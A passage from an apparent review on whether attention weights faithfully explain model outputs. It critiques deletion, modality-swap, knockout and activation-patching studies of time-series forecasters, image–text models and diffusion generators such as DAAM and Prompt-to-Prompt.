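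The score also penalises any model whose forecast depends a little on many inputs. The last column is for DLinear, a linear forecaster whose attributions are exact by construction but still score as low as 0.387. PatchDecomp, whose forecast is an exact sum of contributions from stretches of the input, scored below zero on the same two datasets as TFT. Those contributions are exact only while its attention weights stay fixed, and deleting a stretch changes the weights. Zheng and colleagues report a random-ranking baseline for their own model but not for TFT, so we can't tell whether TFT's ranking beats chance. They also tested a reduced TFT without static or known future inputs.

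Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) did include random rankings in *NVExplain*, which explains forecasts from the pretrained model MOMENT. They ranked the last 128 time steps (*lags*) by attention weight, integrated gradients, TimeSHAP (a version of Shapley values for time series) and their own method. For each of 72 future steps, they replaced the top-ranked lags with the dataset's mean. A step passes if this changes the forecast by at least a set fraction of its size and by clearly more than replacing random or bottom-ranked lags does. The table gives the percentage of steps that passed.

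| Ranking | Weather | Influenza | Exchange rates | ETTh1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.4 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 13.9 |
| Attention | 54.2 | 15.6 | 13.3 | 21.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 48.5 | 76.1 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| TimeSHAP | 64.8 | 44.4 | 67.6 | 99.1 |
| NVExplain, flow only | 96.3 | 67.1 | 88.9 | 99.1 |
| NVExplain, full method | 72.1 | 50.6 | 59.9 | 96.8 |

Attention did slightly worse than random on exchange rates and influenza, but beat integrated gradients on weather. A second measure, the gap, is the forecast change from removing the top-ranked lags minus the change from removing the bottom-ranked ones. For attention, the gap was negative on every dataset except influenza. On ETTh1, removing the top lags changed the forecast by 0.229 and removing the bottom ones changed it by 0.316, so the least attended lags mattered more.

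These figures are evidence against treating attention as an explanation of MOMENT's forecasts, but the measures have weaknesses. Erasing random lags changed the ETTh1 forecast by only 0.115, less than erasing the lags at either end of the attention ranking. This may be because attention ranks neighbouring lags together, and erasing a block probably does more damage than erasing scattered points. Dividing the change by the size of the forecast also makes the test easy to pass when the forecast is near zero. The paper doesn't specify which layer or heads supplied the attention weights, although weights can differ greatly between layers and heads.

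The success of the flow-only method raises a larger doubt. It measures how far the model's internal vector moves each time the input window advances by one step, and scores a lag j for future step h by

S(j, h) = Σ mₐ e^(−a/sₕ), summed over a from 0 to j − 1

The movements mₐ can't be negative, so adding terms never lowers the score. As published, the formula therefore ranks the lags in the same order for every input. Sorting them by age would do the same without running the model. The published heatmap shows higher scores for recent lags. A fixed order that puts recent lags first could get a high pass rate here because recent values matter in most forecasts. A high pass rate would then be weak evidence that a method explains an individual forecast.

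### Known lags and peak hours

Synthetic data avoid some of these problems because the researcher chooses the lags that matter. Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025) built eight such datasets in *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* and compared the attention maps of several forecasters with the true lags by eye. TFT's maps matched the lags poorly on two datasets and relatively better on the other six. PatchTST, which attends over short stretches of a series, roughly located the lags. iTransformer did not, because each of its tokens represents an entire series and its attention weights therefore have no time axis.

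The two datasets on which TFT did poorly are the only ones whose important lags all fall within the last 46 steps. TFT's recurrent layers may carry recent information to the forecast well enough that attention adds little. In that case, the attention map would leave out inputs that the model uses. Delibasoglu and Heintz don't test this explanation, and a comparison by eye is weak evidence for it.

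Their own model, CrossScaleNet, uses a form of cross-attention between a first forecast and the input at other time scales. Its maps came closest to the true lags, though not always at the exact steps. On air pollution data from Beijing, deleting the most attended 10% of time steps gave a score of 0.373, and deleting 50% raised it only to 0.432. Most of the effect therefore came from the top tenth, as expected if the map is faithful. The effect was less concentrated on electricity data, where the score rose from 0.167 to 0.430. The paper gives no scores for deleting random time steps.

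*When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (Akamatsu and Yamanaka, 2026) tests whether the hour of the next day that receives the most attention determines the predicted peak in electricity demand. The model uses cross-attention in the ordinary sense. It turns a week of demand in Panama into an image and encodes it. One vector that summarises this history then queries 24 vectors, one for each hour of the next day, which contain weather and calendar data.

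Over 31 days, the forecast peak had a median error of 0 hours and matched the real peak exactly on 51.6% of days. The attention peak had a median error of 5 hours and never matched the real peak exactly. Attention within an hour of the predicted peak was 1.11 times what it would be if attention were spread evenly. In three training runs with different random seeds, the attention peak's median error was 4.5, 6 and 1 hours, so its position depends partly on the seed.

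The attention maps were nonetheless consistent from day to day, with an average correlation of 0.83 with the mean map. They also became almost flat when Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced all the weather values with their averages. This flattening is limited evidence about the model, because the remaining inputs record holidays and school days, which hardly vary within a day. The 24 vectors therefore become nearly identical, and the softmax gives them nearly equal weights. The researchers also recorded how the attention changed but not how the forecast did, so the weather's effect on the forecast remains unknown.

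Akamatsu and Yamanaka rightly don't conclude that the attention is meaningless. The model uses a single set of weights for all 24 forecast hours, and a hot morning could affect an afternoon peak more than the afternoon's own weather does. Copying the demand from a week earlier also gives a median error of 0 hours, so the model could have taken the peak's timing from past demand. Their result rules out one natural interpretation of the attention map in one model.

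### A design that makes the weights easier to read

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) report a more favourable result for *CVTA*, a model for series with irregular measurements, such as hospital records. It summarises each variable by its latest value, the time since it was measured and its recent slope, then applies attention across the variables, which no encoder has mixed beforehand. Joshi and Hauskrecht state that they verified the faithfulness of its explanations with attention-erasure tests, which remove what the model attends to and check the effect.

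Even here, the part of the model that handles recent values computes its attention weights without using the values themselves. The queries depend only on which variable the model is forecasting, and the keys depend on the time since the last measurement and on whether one exists. The measured value enters only through the value vector. A potassium reading therefore gets the same weight whether it is normal or dangerous, so the weight can't explain why a dangerous reading changed the forecast. The model also adds each variable's latest value directly to its forecast, outside attention, so the weights apply only to the predicted change from that value.

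Large pretrained forecasters spread their calculations over many layers, and researchers can test them by intervening. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) blocks the attention links from one series to another in such models, in one layer or several, and measures how much of the forecast's response disappears. One of the models, Chronos-2, depended on both early and late exchanges between series, so an attention map from a single layer would have shown only part of that process.

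### What a daily spike supports

A daily spike in an attention map is still useful for checking lags. If a model of hourly demand attended mainly to inputs from 23 hours ago instead of 24, a developer would have good reason to look for misaligned timestamps. Lim and colleagues also suggest that a developer could lengthen the input window if attention peaks at its very start. The developer can then retrain the model to see whether the extra history helps.

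The height of a spike doesn't measure how much that hour affects the forecast. TFT receives the hour of the day as an input, so the vectors for 5 p.m. on different days are partly alike and tend to get similar scores from the same query. Demand at 5 p.m. yesterday is also usually close to demand at 5 p.m. the day before, so deleting one of the two values might barely change the forecast, even if its spike is tall.

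## Removing or swapping one modality

Removing an entire modality removes all its near-duplicate values at once, such as demand at 5 p.m. on successive days, so the model has no copy left to use unless the other modality contains the same information. The resulting effect on the model's output includes every route from input to output, whereas an attention map covers one step on one of those routes.

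Deleting a modality shows whether it contributes anything to the output, while swapping in mismatched content shows whether that contribution depends on the content. If a forecasting model adds 2 to its output whenever it receives any text, deleting the text changes the forecast by 2, but swapping in text from another month doesn't change it. Swapping also keeps the input realistic, whereas many models were not trained on empty inputs. But mismatched content can make a model perform worse than it would with none, and if the texts are all similar, swapping them changes little even when the model makes full use of them.

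The result also depends on whether the researcher records the change in the forecast or the change in its error. A forecast that moves from 1 above the true value to 1 below it has changed by 2, but its squared error is the same. The result depends, too, on whether the researcher trains a new model on the changed input, as in a Granger test, or keeps the original one.

### Early measures for images and text

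Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, chose deletion partly because it avoids interpreting attention. They tested five image–text models based on BERT on 1,000 photographs with human-written captions. In one test they hid a phrase in the caption, such as "girl", and measured how well the model predicted it with and without the picture. In the other they hid an object in the picture and removed the caption. To remove a picture, they replaced every region's vector with an average vector, which carries no information but still looks like a normal input.

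Removing the picture raised the models' loss on the hidden words (a measure of how far their probabilities were from the right answer) by up to 25%. Removing the caption raised the loss on the hidden objects by only 1% to 10%. The two losses are different measures, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, Cao and colleagues had found in 2020 that text dominated attention in two of these architectures. Anyone who treated those attention weights as a measure of influence would have expected removing the caption to matter more than removing the picture.

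The asymmetry may come from the training data. The models learned to name objects from the labels of an automatic detector. On a subset where these labels could be compared with human ones, the detector's first choice matched only 38% of the time. Frank and colleagues suspect that the models never learned to use captions for this task because captions did little to help predict such noisy labels.

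They also found that, without the picture, the models predicted hidden words worse than a text-only BERT trained on the same captions. A model trained with pictures learns to depend on them, so removing a picture can hurt its predictions more than having the picture helped them.

Deletion doesn't show whether a model combines its two inputs or merely adds up two separate judgements. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, tested this by pairing every text in a test set with every image, including all the mismatched ones. Their measure, EMAP, replaces the model's score for a text and its image with

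(average score of this text over all images) + (average score of this image over all texts) − (average score over all pairs)

EMAP computes the closest approximation to the model, in squared error, that adds a contribution from the text to one from the image. For example, suppose a model is given two captions and two pictures, and scores 1 for a matching pair and 0 for a mismatch. Each caption's average score is 0.5, as are each picture's average and the overall average. EMAP adds the caption's average to the picture's and subtracts the overall average, so every pair gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the approximation can't distinguish matches from mismatches. If the model had only added a score for the caption to a score for the picture, EMAP would have returned its scores unchanged.

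When EMAP was used to remove any combination of the inputs, the accuracy of LXMERT fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, two sets of questions about pictures that were designed to require both inputs. On six of seven tasks based on social media posts, accuracy hardly fell. In one of these, judging the sentiment of tweets with pictures, a model that could combine the inputs reached 80.9%, compared with 76.1% for a purely additive one. The first model still reached 80.7% after EMAP, so the gap between the two is not evidence that it gained much from combining the inputs.

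On two of the six tasks, the best model was a version of LXMERT. The sum of a text-only score and an image-only score accounted for its performance, but its cross-attention would still have produced maps of words attending to parts of the image.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object to measuring importance by accuracy. Suppose a model has to judge whether a caption fits a picture, and it correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a picture of a dog. If a researcher deletes or swaps the picture, the model will still reject the pair, so the picture appears to have no importance. Accuracy also gives no credit to a picture that the model used but misread. Their alternative starts from the Shapley value φ of each token, which describes the model's output whether or not it is right. The text's share is

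(sum of |φ| over text tokens) / (sum of |φ| over all tokens)

On a benchmark of captions with small errors, the text's average share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. The share also varies with the input. For LXMERT, it was 35.5% when photographs had their own captions and 62.8% when they had random ones.

These shares always add up to 100%, just as attention weights add up to 1, so a model whose output barely depends on either input could still get 50% for each. The absolute values also count sampling errors as contributions. For an input of 40 tokens, the method tries only 81 of about a trillion possible sets, and an error in either direction makes a token look more active.

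Parcalabescu and Frank use their measure to settle an apparent contradiction. Frank and colleagues had found that LXMERT relied more on vision, while a score based on swapping inputs suggested that it relied more on text. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the conflict to the use of accuracy, but Frank and colleagues had measured loss, and the difference in tasks is a simpler explanation. Frank and colleagues had LXMERT fill in hidden words and objects, whereas the swap score came from question answering. For question answering, deletion and swapping both suggest that LXMERT relies more on text. Its accuracy falls from 72.5% to 31% without the picture and to 8% without the question, and its swap score is 32.5 for the picture and 41.6 for the question. A modality's importance to a model therefore depends on the task.

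### Five replacement texts for three forecasters

Papers on forecasting with text usually compare the full model with a version whose text branch is off, which is a deletion test. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics or Structure?*, swapped the text as well. They used Time-MMD, a benchmark that pairs numeric series from nine fields, such as agriculture, health and traffic, with written reports. They tested three models whose developers had reported gains from text on it:

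- AURORA is a pretrained forecaster that compresses each text into ten vectors, which the numeric part of the model reads through cross-attention.
- TaTS converts the text into extra channels beside the numeric series.
- MM-TSFlib adds a vector computed from the text to the numeric forecast.

All three use a frozen text encoder, either BERT or GPT-2. Sridhar and colleagues left the numbers unchanged and replaced every text in five ways. The table shows how much each replacement changed the mean squared error, averaged over fields, forecast lengths and random seeds. For TaTS and MM-TSFlib, the average also covers eight numeric models (*backbones*).

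| Text given to the model | AURORA | MM-TSFlib | TaTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (an empty string) | +0.02% | +0.05% | 0.00% |
| The same short sentence every time | +0.03% | +0.16% | 0.00% |
| A text from another date in the same field | 0.00% | −0.01% | 0.00% |
| A text from a different field | −0.01% | −0.03% | 0.00% |
| The true future values, written out | +0.02% | −0.14% | 0.00% |
| Standard text-free version of the model | 0.00% | +1.87% | +7.54% |

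Every replacement changed the average error by less than 0.5%. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the text's content does not produce the reported gains on this benchmark. They give less weight to the row with the future values, because BERT and GPT-2 split numbers into fragments that may not preserve the numbers' magnitudes.

The null result is strong for the average error, but it is narrower than it seems because only AURORA kept the same parameters throughout. Sridhar and colleagues retrained TaTS and MM-TSFlib on each set of replacement texts. For those two models, the experiment shows that training with real reports gives no better forecasts than training with one meaningless sentence. A model trained on the real reports might still change its forecasts if given a wrong one.

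The average also hides changes in most fields. AURORA's error is 72.7 for the Security series and at most 1.55 for any other, so Security accounts for 94% of the average. If a replacement text raised the error in all eight other fields by 5%, the average would rise by less than 0.3%. AURORA's error on the Economy series fell by 3.5% with empty texts and rose by 4.7% with the repeated sentence. Sridhar and colleagues attribute such changes to noise on a very small error, 0.033. But they also report that AURORA gives identical results when run twice with the same seed, so the text must have altered those forecasts, even if it didn't improve them overall.

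With five of TaTS's eight backbones, the change was 0.00% in every field for every text, which is surprising because separately trained networks rarely agree so closely. One of the five is DLinear, which in its standard form forecasts each channel from that channel alone, so text in an extra channel can't affect the forecast. In the other four, the text may enter at too small a scale to matter. Results from a model that can't receive the text are little evidence of whether the text is useful.

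### A numeric column that travels with the text

If the text makes no difference, the gains of 1.87% and 7.54% over the text-free versions must come from something else. Sridhar and colleagues traced them to a column of numbers in the benchmark's files. For each date, it contains a forecast that a language model made from the series' own past, and it behaves much like a running average. With p for this column, the default formulas are

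TaTS: forecast = 0.5 × backbone output + 0.5 × p

MM-TSFlib: forecast = 0.9 × backbone output + 0.1 × (text vector + p)

The standard text-free versions set the weight of the second term to zero, which removes p along with the text. The effect attributed to the text in the usual comparison therefore includes whatever p contributes. For TaTS, the blending with p appears in the released code but not in the paper that introduced the model.

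To separate the two, Sridhar and colleagues tested each of three kinds of text with the column intact and with it set to zero. The table gives the change in error relative to the original text with the column intact.

| Text | MM-TSFlib, column intact | MM-TSFlib, column zero | TaTS, column intact | TaTS, column zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | +1.52% | 0 | +20.16% |
| Empty | +0.05% | +1.62% | 0.00% | +20.17% |
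| Repeated sentence | +0.16% | +1.63% | 0.00% | +20.16% |

This is convincing for MM-TSFlib because zeroing the column accounts for most of the 1.87%, the confidence intervals of the two figures overlap, and the text makes almost no difference with or without the column.

TaTS is less clear, because zeroing the column also shrinks the forecast. If the backbone and the column both predict 10, the forecast drops from 10 to 5, so the 20% exaggerates how informative the column is. Sridhar and colleagues prefer the comparison with the text-free version, at about 7.5%, but that removes the text and the column together. The case for the column in TaTS therefore rests on the finding that no text swap changed the error. A fault in the released code had kept the layer that converts the text at its random starting values, but this does not explain the finding, because the swaps still had no effect after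 Sridhar and colleagues fixed it.

### What the tests of AURORA's cross-attention show

AURORA doesn't read the numeric column, so its null result needs another explanation. Sridhar and colleagues looked for it inside the model and concluded that the text pathway is trained but "content-blind". Their evidence includes the cross-attention weights over the ten text vectors, summarised by a normalised entropy:

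H = −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ / ln 10

H is 1 if every vector receives a weight of 0.1 and 0 if one receives all the weight. H was 0.975 or 0.976 for every kind of text, including the empty string and the list of future values. A head that gave one vector a weight of 0.215 and the others about 0.087 each would also have an H of 0.975.

A model's output can still depend on the content of the text when its attention is nearly even. If all ten weights are 0.1, the head's output is the average of the ten values, which are computed from the text. One text could give an average of 3 and another an average of 7 with the same weights. Entropy also stays the same when the weights swap positions, so equal entropies don't show that the attention map was constant. The attention may be nearly even because all ten vectors summarise the same text.

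In a second probe, Sridhar and colleagues measured how much text changed AURORA's forecast itself. They ran the model with and without text, averaged ten random samples of each forecast, and calculated the squared distance between the two averages. It was at most 0.058, which they describe as two orders of magnitude below the model's squared error of about 8.6. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because a small change in the forecast can produce a much larger change in squared error. A squared error of 8.6 corresponds to a miss of 2.93. If the text moves the forecast another 0.2 away from the truth, the squared distance between the forecasts is only 0.04, but the squared error rises by 14%, to 9.8. Most of the 8.6 also comes from the Security series.

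The probe is also noisy. Its value was 0.041 with the original text and 0.028 in a run that differed only in the numeric column, which AURORA ignores. It was 0.035 in the row for the text-free version, where neither forecast should have used any text. Differences of this size could come entirely from random sampling, so the probe can't be used to tell whether the text affects the forecast slightly or not at all.

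The third probe found non-zero gradients at the text vectors, so the loss responds to small changes in those vectors. This fits poorly with a pathway that has no effect. Sridhar and colleagues take the gradients as a sign that training had reached the pathway, but an untrained network would have non-zero gradients too.

A more basic problem is that switching AURORA's text off changed the error by exactly 0.00% in all nine fields of the main results, although giving it an empty text changed the Economy error by 3.5%. AURORA's released code has no such switch, so Sridhar and colleagues added one. Most likely, it had no effect and the "text-free" run used the original text. In any case, their table shows no gain for AURORA to explain. The swaps are still good evidence that AURORA's average error hardly depends on the reports' content, but they don't explain the gain its developers had reported.

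### Texts about the period to be forecast

A swap had a large effect in another benchmark. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) had criticised Time-MMD in *FIDEL-TS* because six of its nine series are monthly, so many of those have only a few hundred observations. They also object that its texts were retrieved from the web afterwards and may reveal later events. If the texts do, the three models in the audit apparently did not use that information.

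Xu and colleagues used mainly weather forecasts, which services publish on a fixed schedule, and avoided news and reports, whose timing is unpredictable. Their best multimodal model, FIATS, receives texts about the period it has to forecast. In the swap test, they gave it texts from random dates or no text. The table shows the mean squared error for forecasts of one day and one week. The last column gives the lowest error among eight models that use only numbers.

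| Series and forecast length | Matching text | Random text | No text | Best numbers-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels in Calgary, day | 0.109 | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.147 |
| Solar panels in Calgary, week | 0.159 | 0.262 | 0.264 | 0.186 |
| German wind and solar power, day | 0.044 | 0.112 | 0.128 | 0.084 |
| German wind and solar power, week | 0.065 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.130 |
| Weather station in Jena, day | 0.333 | 0.431 | 0.478 | 0.356 |
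| Weather station in Jena, week | 0.451 | 0.558 | 0.555 | 0.540 |

FIATS did about as well with text from random dates as with no text, and much worse in both cases than with the matching text. This is expected if FIATS uses the text's content, since a text branch that contributed only a fixed adjustment would have worked equally well with random and matching text.

The drop overstates the value of the text, however. For a week of solar power in Calgary, removing the text raises FIATS's error by 66%, but with the text its error is only 15% lower than the best numbers-only model's. Without text, FIATS does much worse than that model in three of the six rows, as the image–text models did without their pictures. The gain from matching text is still substantial when measured against the numbers-only models, ranging from 6% to 50%.

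The gain also depends on the series and the model. On data from the Californian electricity grid, FIATS did worse than the best numbers-only model at every forecast length. GPT4MTS, which receives text only about the past, did not beat the best numbers-only model on any of the benchmark's six datasets. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the text. This is plausible, but FIATS and GPT4MTS differ in many other ways.

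Results for longer periods call for more caution. The benchmark matches the text to each date in the forecast period, which can be a month long, and no weather service can predict the weather on individual days that far ahead. Those results may show how FIATS uses accurate information about the future, but a power company wouldn't have that information.

Solar power is a rare case in which an effect within the model probably corresponds to a causal influence in the world, since we know from physics, rather than from the swap test, that clouds reduce the output of solar panels.

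### When text adds something new

*Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without text on 14 forecasting tasks, eight of them from Time-MMD. A numbers-only model had the lowest squared error on six tasks and the lowest absolute error on seven. For Chronos, one of the strongest forecasters, adding text made no statistically significant difference overall. Text helped weaker forecasters more, and it helped more when there was plenty of training data.

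The most useful experiment for interpreting the two benchmarks uses simulated series. Zhang and colleagues generated series whose trend changes and added a text such as "decreasing trend". In one version, the change comes exactly where the forecast begins, so only the text contains information about it. In the other, it comes earlier, so the model can also detect it from the numbers. They repeated this with changes in frequency and with sudden spikes. The table gives squared errors.

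| What the text describes | New information, numbers only | New information, with text | Redundant, numbers only | Redundant, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.811 | 0.477 | 0.449 | 0.428 |
| Frequency | 0.299 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Spikes | 3.851 | 3.267 | 5.798 | 5.714 |

Text that contained new information reduced the error by 15% to 97%, while text that repeated information already in the numbers made little difference. On real series, text that described only the past gave the highest error of all the versions tested. This suggests that models such as UniCast, whose text describes the input series itself, may not benefit from that text.

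The weather forecasts in Fidel-TS contain the kind of new information that helped in these simulations, while many of Time-MMD's reports probably don't. Time-MMD's texts are also repetitive, at least as a frozen encoder represents them. Sridhar and colleagues found that the vectors of consecutive texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.992 with GPT-2 and 0.969 with BERT, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Shuffling the texts lowered the averages only to 0.956 and 0.916, so the encoders produce nearly the same vector for almost any two reports from one field. Swapping such vectors would change little, even in a model that used them well.

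Freezing the encoder may make this worse. On five datasets, Zhang and colleagues measured an average error of 0.412 without text, 0.406 with text and a frozen encoder, and 0.364 when they trained only the encoder's normalisation layers. Training the whole encoder gave 0.427, so more training isn't always better. Their models also benefited from texts that stated the exact change at the next step, whereas a list of future values made no difference to the models in the audit. But a frozen encoder can't be the full explanation, because FIATS gains a great deal from texts even though the Fidel-TS software, by default, also turns them into vectors with a ready-made encoder.

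The Time-MMD reports may also have some use. Shuffling the texts raised TAC-Time's error on a traffic series, and Time-MMD has a traffic field. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, adding text lowered Chronos's error on Time-MMD's Environment series from 0.466 to 0.422 with the partly trained encoder, but raised it to 0.473 with the frozen one. The study didn't test swapped texts in that comparison, so part of the improvement could come from the extra trainable parameters.

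Running the models on each other's benchmarks would help separate these explanations. If AURORA and MM-TSFlib got worse with mismatched weather forecasts, the texts in Time-MMD would be the likely reason for their null results. If they also ignored the weather forecasts, while FIATS continued to use them, the problem would lie in how AURORA and MM-TSFlib process text. To avoid the ambiguities of the audit, the researchers would have to keep each trained model fixed during the swaps, report every series separately, and record how much both the model's predictions and its errors change.

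## Blocking or replacing attention in image–text models

Removing or swapping a whole modality measures its total effect on the output but doesn't show how its content reaches the output. To trace that route, researchers keep the input fixed and change the model's internal values during a run. *Attention knockout* blocks chosen attention links, and *activation patching* copies internal values from a run on one input into a run on another. Both measure effects within the model, so they can test what an attention map suggests about a particular route.

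### How the two interventions work

In a knockout, the researcher runs the model twice on the same input. The first run is normal, and the researcher records the model's answer. In the second run, the researcher blocks a set of links, such as every link that lets the word being written attend to the picture, by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, usually in all heads and often in many layers. The softmax then rescales the remaining weights. The change in the answer is the effect of blocking those links.

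Activation patching needs two inputs with different correct answers. Suppose picture A shows a circle on the left, picture B shows it on the right, and the question is the same for both.

1. Run the model on B and save the vectors at chosen positions in one layer.
2. Run the model on A and record the probability of B's answer, "right".
3. Run the model on A again, overwrite the vectors at those positions with the saved ones, and let the later layers continue as usual.

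If "right" becomes more likely, the copied vectors contained information about the circle's position that later layers used. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, express the change as a restoration score:

(P after patching − P on A) / (P on B − P on A)

Here P is the probability of B's answer. If P is 0.02 on A, 0.92 on B and 0.47 after patching, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means the copied vectors switched the answer completely.

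Salazar and colleagues also note that knocking out a path shows how much worse the model performs without it, but not whether the model normally uses it. If the picture's content can reach the answer by two paths and either is enough, knocking out one changes nothing, even if the content normally travels along it. Patching comes closer to showing normal use because it leaves both paths open, but the patched run combines contradictory parts of two pictures.

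### Dropping image positions in Llama 3.2 Vision

Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision is one of the few recent image–text models with true cross-attention. Its text positions attend to between 1,601 and 6,404 encoded image positions, depending on the image's resolution. In *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to save memory by dropping the image positions that receive little attention.

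Each head in the first cross-attention layer selected a fixed share of the image positions, taking those with the highest total weight in that head across all the words in the prompt. The model kept every position that at least one head had selected and passed only those to the later cross-attention layers. The table gives the 11-billion-parameter model's scores on four benchmarks. The share kept varies because the heads' selections overlap more on some benchmarks than on others.

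| Selected by each head | Kept in total | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 72.6 | 1,686 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| 25% | 62–73% | 72.3 | 1,687 | 47.3 | 88.1 |
| 20% | 47–62% | 72.1 | 1,683 | 47.3 | 87.3 |
| 15% | 37–49% | 71.4 | 1,669 | 45.3 | 88.3 |
| 10% | 27–35% | 69.8 | 1,676 | 39.3 | 84.9 |
| 5% | 14–21% | 62.3 | 1,586 | 33.0 | 83.5 |

About half the positions can be removed before the scores fall noticeably. Beyond that, MMVP scores drop the most, presumably because the test uses pairs of pictures that a standard image encoder confuses, so the answers depend on fine detail. The 90-billion-parameter model also kept its scores with about half of its positions left.

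Much of this tolerance comes from redundancy in the picture. When Lee and colleagues kept every second position regardless of attention, the 11-billion-parameter model scored 71.8 on SEED-Bench, almost the same as the 72.1 it scored with a similar number of positions chosen by attention. Choosing by attention helped more on MME, where the model scored 1,683, compared with 1,628 for every second position. Keeping a random half gave lower scores than either method, 67.0 on SEED-Bench and 1,537 on MME, perhaps because random selection leaves larger gaps in the picture.

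The experiment supports the claim that the model can do without most of the positions that receive little attention if it keeps the others. It doesn't show that the dropped patches were irrelevant, because the first cross-attention layer still attends to every position and the image encoder has already mixed content between patches. Lee and colleagues also didn't test dropping the most attended positions and keeping the rest.

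In their heatmaps, the same image positions attracted attention whatever the word in the prompt, and the pattern hardly changed between cross-attention layers. Such a map may be a reasonable guide to which parts of the picture to store, but it can't explain why the model wrote one word and not another, because it would look much the same for both.

### Switching off cross-attention layers

In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) tested whole layers of the 90-billion-parameter Llama model, which has a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer. They first kept only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65, then only those outside that range. The first two rows of the table give the scores as a percentage of the full model's. The last row, calculated from other figures in the paper, gives the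 corresponding percentages for InternVL2-8B when it answers without a picture.

| | Multiple choice (4 tasks) | Open questions (2 tasks) | CV-Bench | Average of all 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layers 10–65 kept | 108.5% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 103.5% |
| Llama, only the others kept | 34.0% | 45.0% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| InternVL2-8B, no picture | 39% | 51% | 73% | 47% |

A model can guess many answers from the question alone, so the 39.5% is not a direct measure of what the outer layers contribute. InternVL2-8B keeps 47% of its score without a picture. The paper gives no such figure for Llama, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the outer layers supply almost nothing useful on their own. The same correction applies to the trimming experiment. Other models in the study score between 36% and 41% on SEED-Bench without a picture, so when the smaller Llama model falls from 72.6 to 62.3,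 it loses roughly 30% of what the picture adds.

This is a stronger test than an ordinary knockout because it shows both that the middle layers are enough without the others and that the others can't replace them. The score above 100% is less meaningful. The same Llama model scores 0.0 on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, which suggests that it sometimes gives answers in a form the scoring software doesn't accept. Switching off some layers could change the form of its answers as well as their content.

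Attention weights sum to 1 in every layer, so a map from an outer layer looks as informative as one from a middle layer. Averaging the maps over all layers therefore gives equal weight to layers that are hardly needed to perform well on these benchmarks.

### How DAAM builds word maps for generated images

In image generators, cross-attention usually runs the other way, with the picture querying the words. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. At every step, each location in the unfinished picture has attention weights that sum to 1 across the prompt's words and special tokens, so a larger weight on one word leaves less for the rest. The weights for a single word across all locations form a map of that word.

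*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces DAAM, a method that combines these maps for the image generator Stable Diffusion. DAAM enlarges each map to the size of the picture and adds the maps up over all heads, layers and steps. To turn the result into an outline, it keeps the locations where the total is at least some fraction of the highest total, and 0.4 worked best.

Tang and colleagues considered gradients and perturbation as alternatives. Gradients would have required a backward pass for every pixel at every step, and even small perturbations produced very different pictures. This sensitivity makes ordinary deletion tests hard to interpret for image generators. If removing "hat" from "monkey with hat walking" also changes the monkey and the background, the difference between the two pictures doesn't show which part of the first picture the word produced.

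The DAAM evaluation used 100 pictures generated from photograph captions, with the objects outlined by hand. The score is the area shared by the map and the hand-drawn outline, divided by the total area the two cover. For 80 common types of object, DAAM scored 64.8%, compared with 20.4% for marking the whole picture and 35.8% for the best unsupervised segmentation program. People also rated maps for 2,800 words on a five-point scale. Average ratings for the six parts of speech that people could judge ranged from 3.4 to 4.2.

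These results are good evidence that the maps are plausible. CLIPSeg, a program trained to outline whatever a text describes, scored 78.6% on the same pictures without access to the generator's internal values. Similarly, statistical aligners beat attention at matching words in translation. Tang and colleagues say they meant the ratings to demonstrate plausibility and concede that different maps could explain the same word, but their conclusion claims to "prove the correctness" of the method. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses DAAM as its baseline but cautions that attention maps are not true object masks. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) selects among the heads, whereas DAAM averages them all.

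One of Tang and colleagues' examples comes closer to testing faithfulness. For the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spreads well beyond the shovel. When they changed the adjective to "metallic" or "wooden" and held the attention maps fixed, the shed also turned grey or wooden. The broad map would score poorly on a segmentation test, even though the adjective did affect the shed.

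Even here, the attention map may link an effect to the wrong word. Stable Diffusion's text encoder can add information from earlier words to a later word's vector before the image model uses it in cross-attention. The vector for "shed" may therefore include information from "rusty", and changing the adjective would then change the shed in the image through that vector.

### Changing a picture by replacing its maps

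In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) used attention maps to edit pictures. Normally, changing one word of a prompt can produce an entirely different picture, even from the same starting noise. Their method generates the original and edited pictures side by side from the same noise. At each step, it replaces the edited picture's attention maps with those of the original, but keeps the value vectors from the new prompt. This is a form of activation patching applied to attention weights.

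The method has three versions:

- To swap a word, such as "bicycle" for "car", it copies all the maps during the early steps and then lets the new prompt produce its own.
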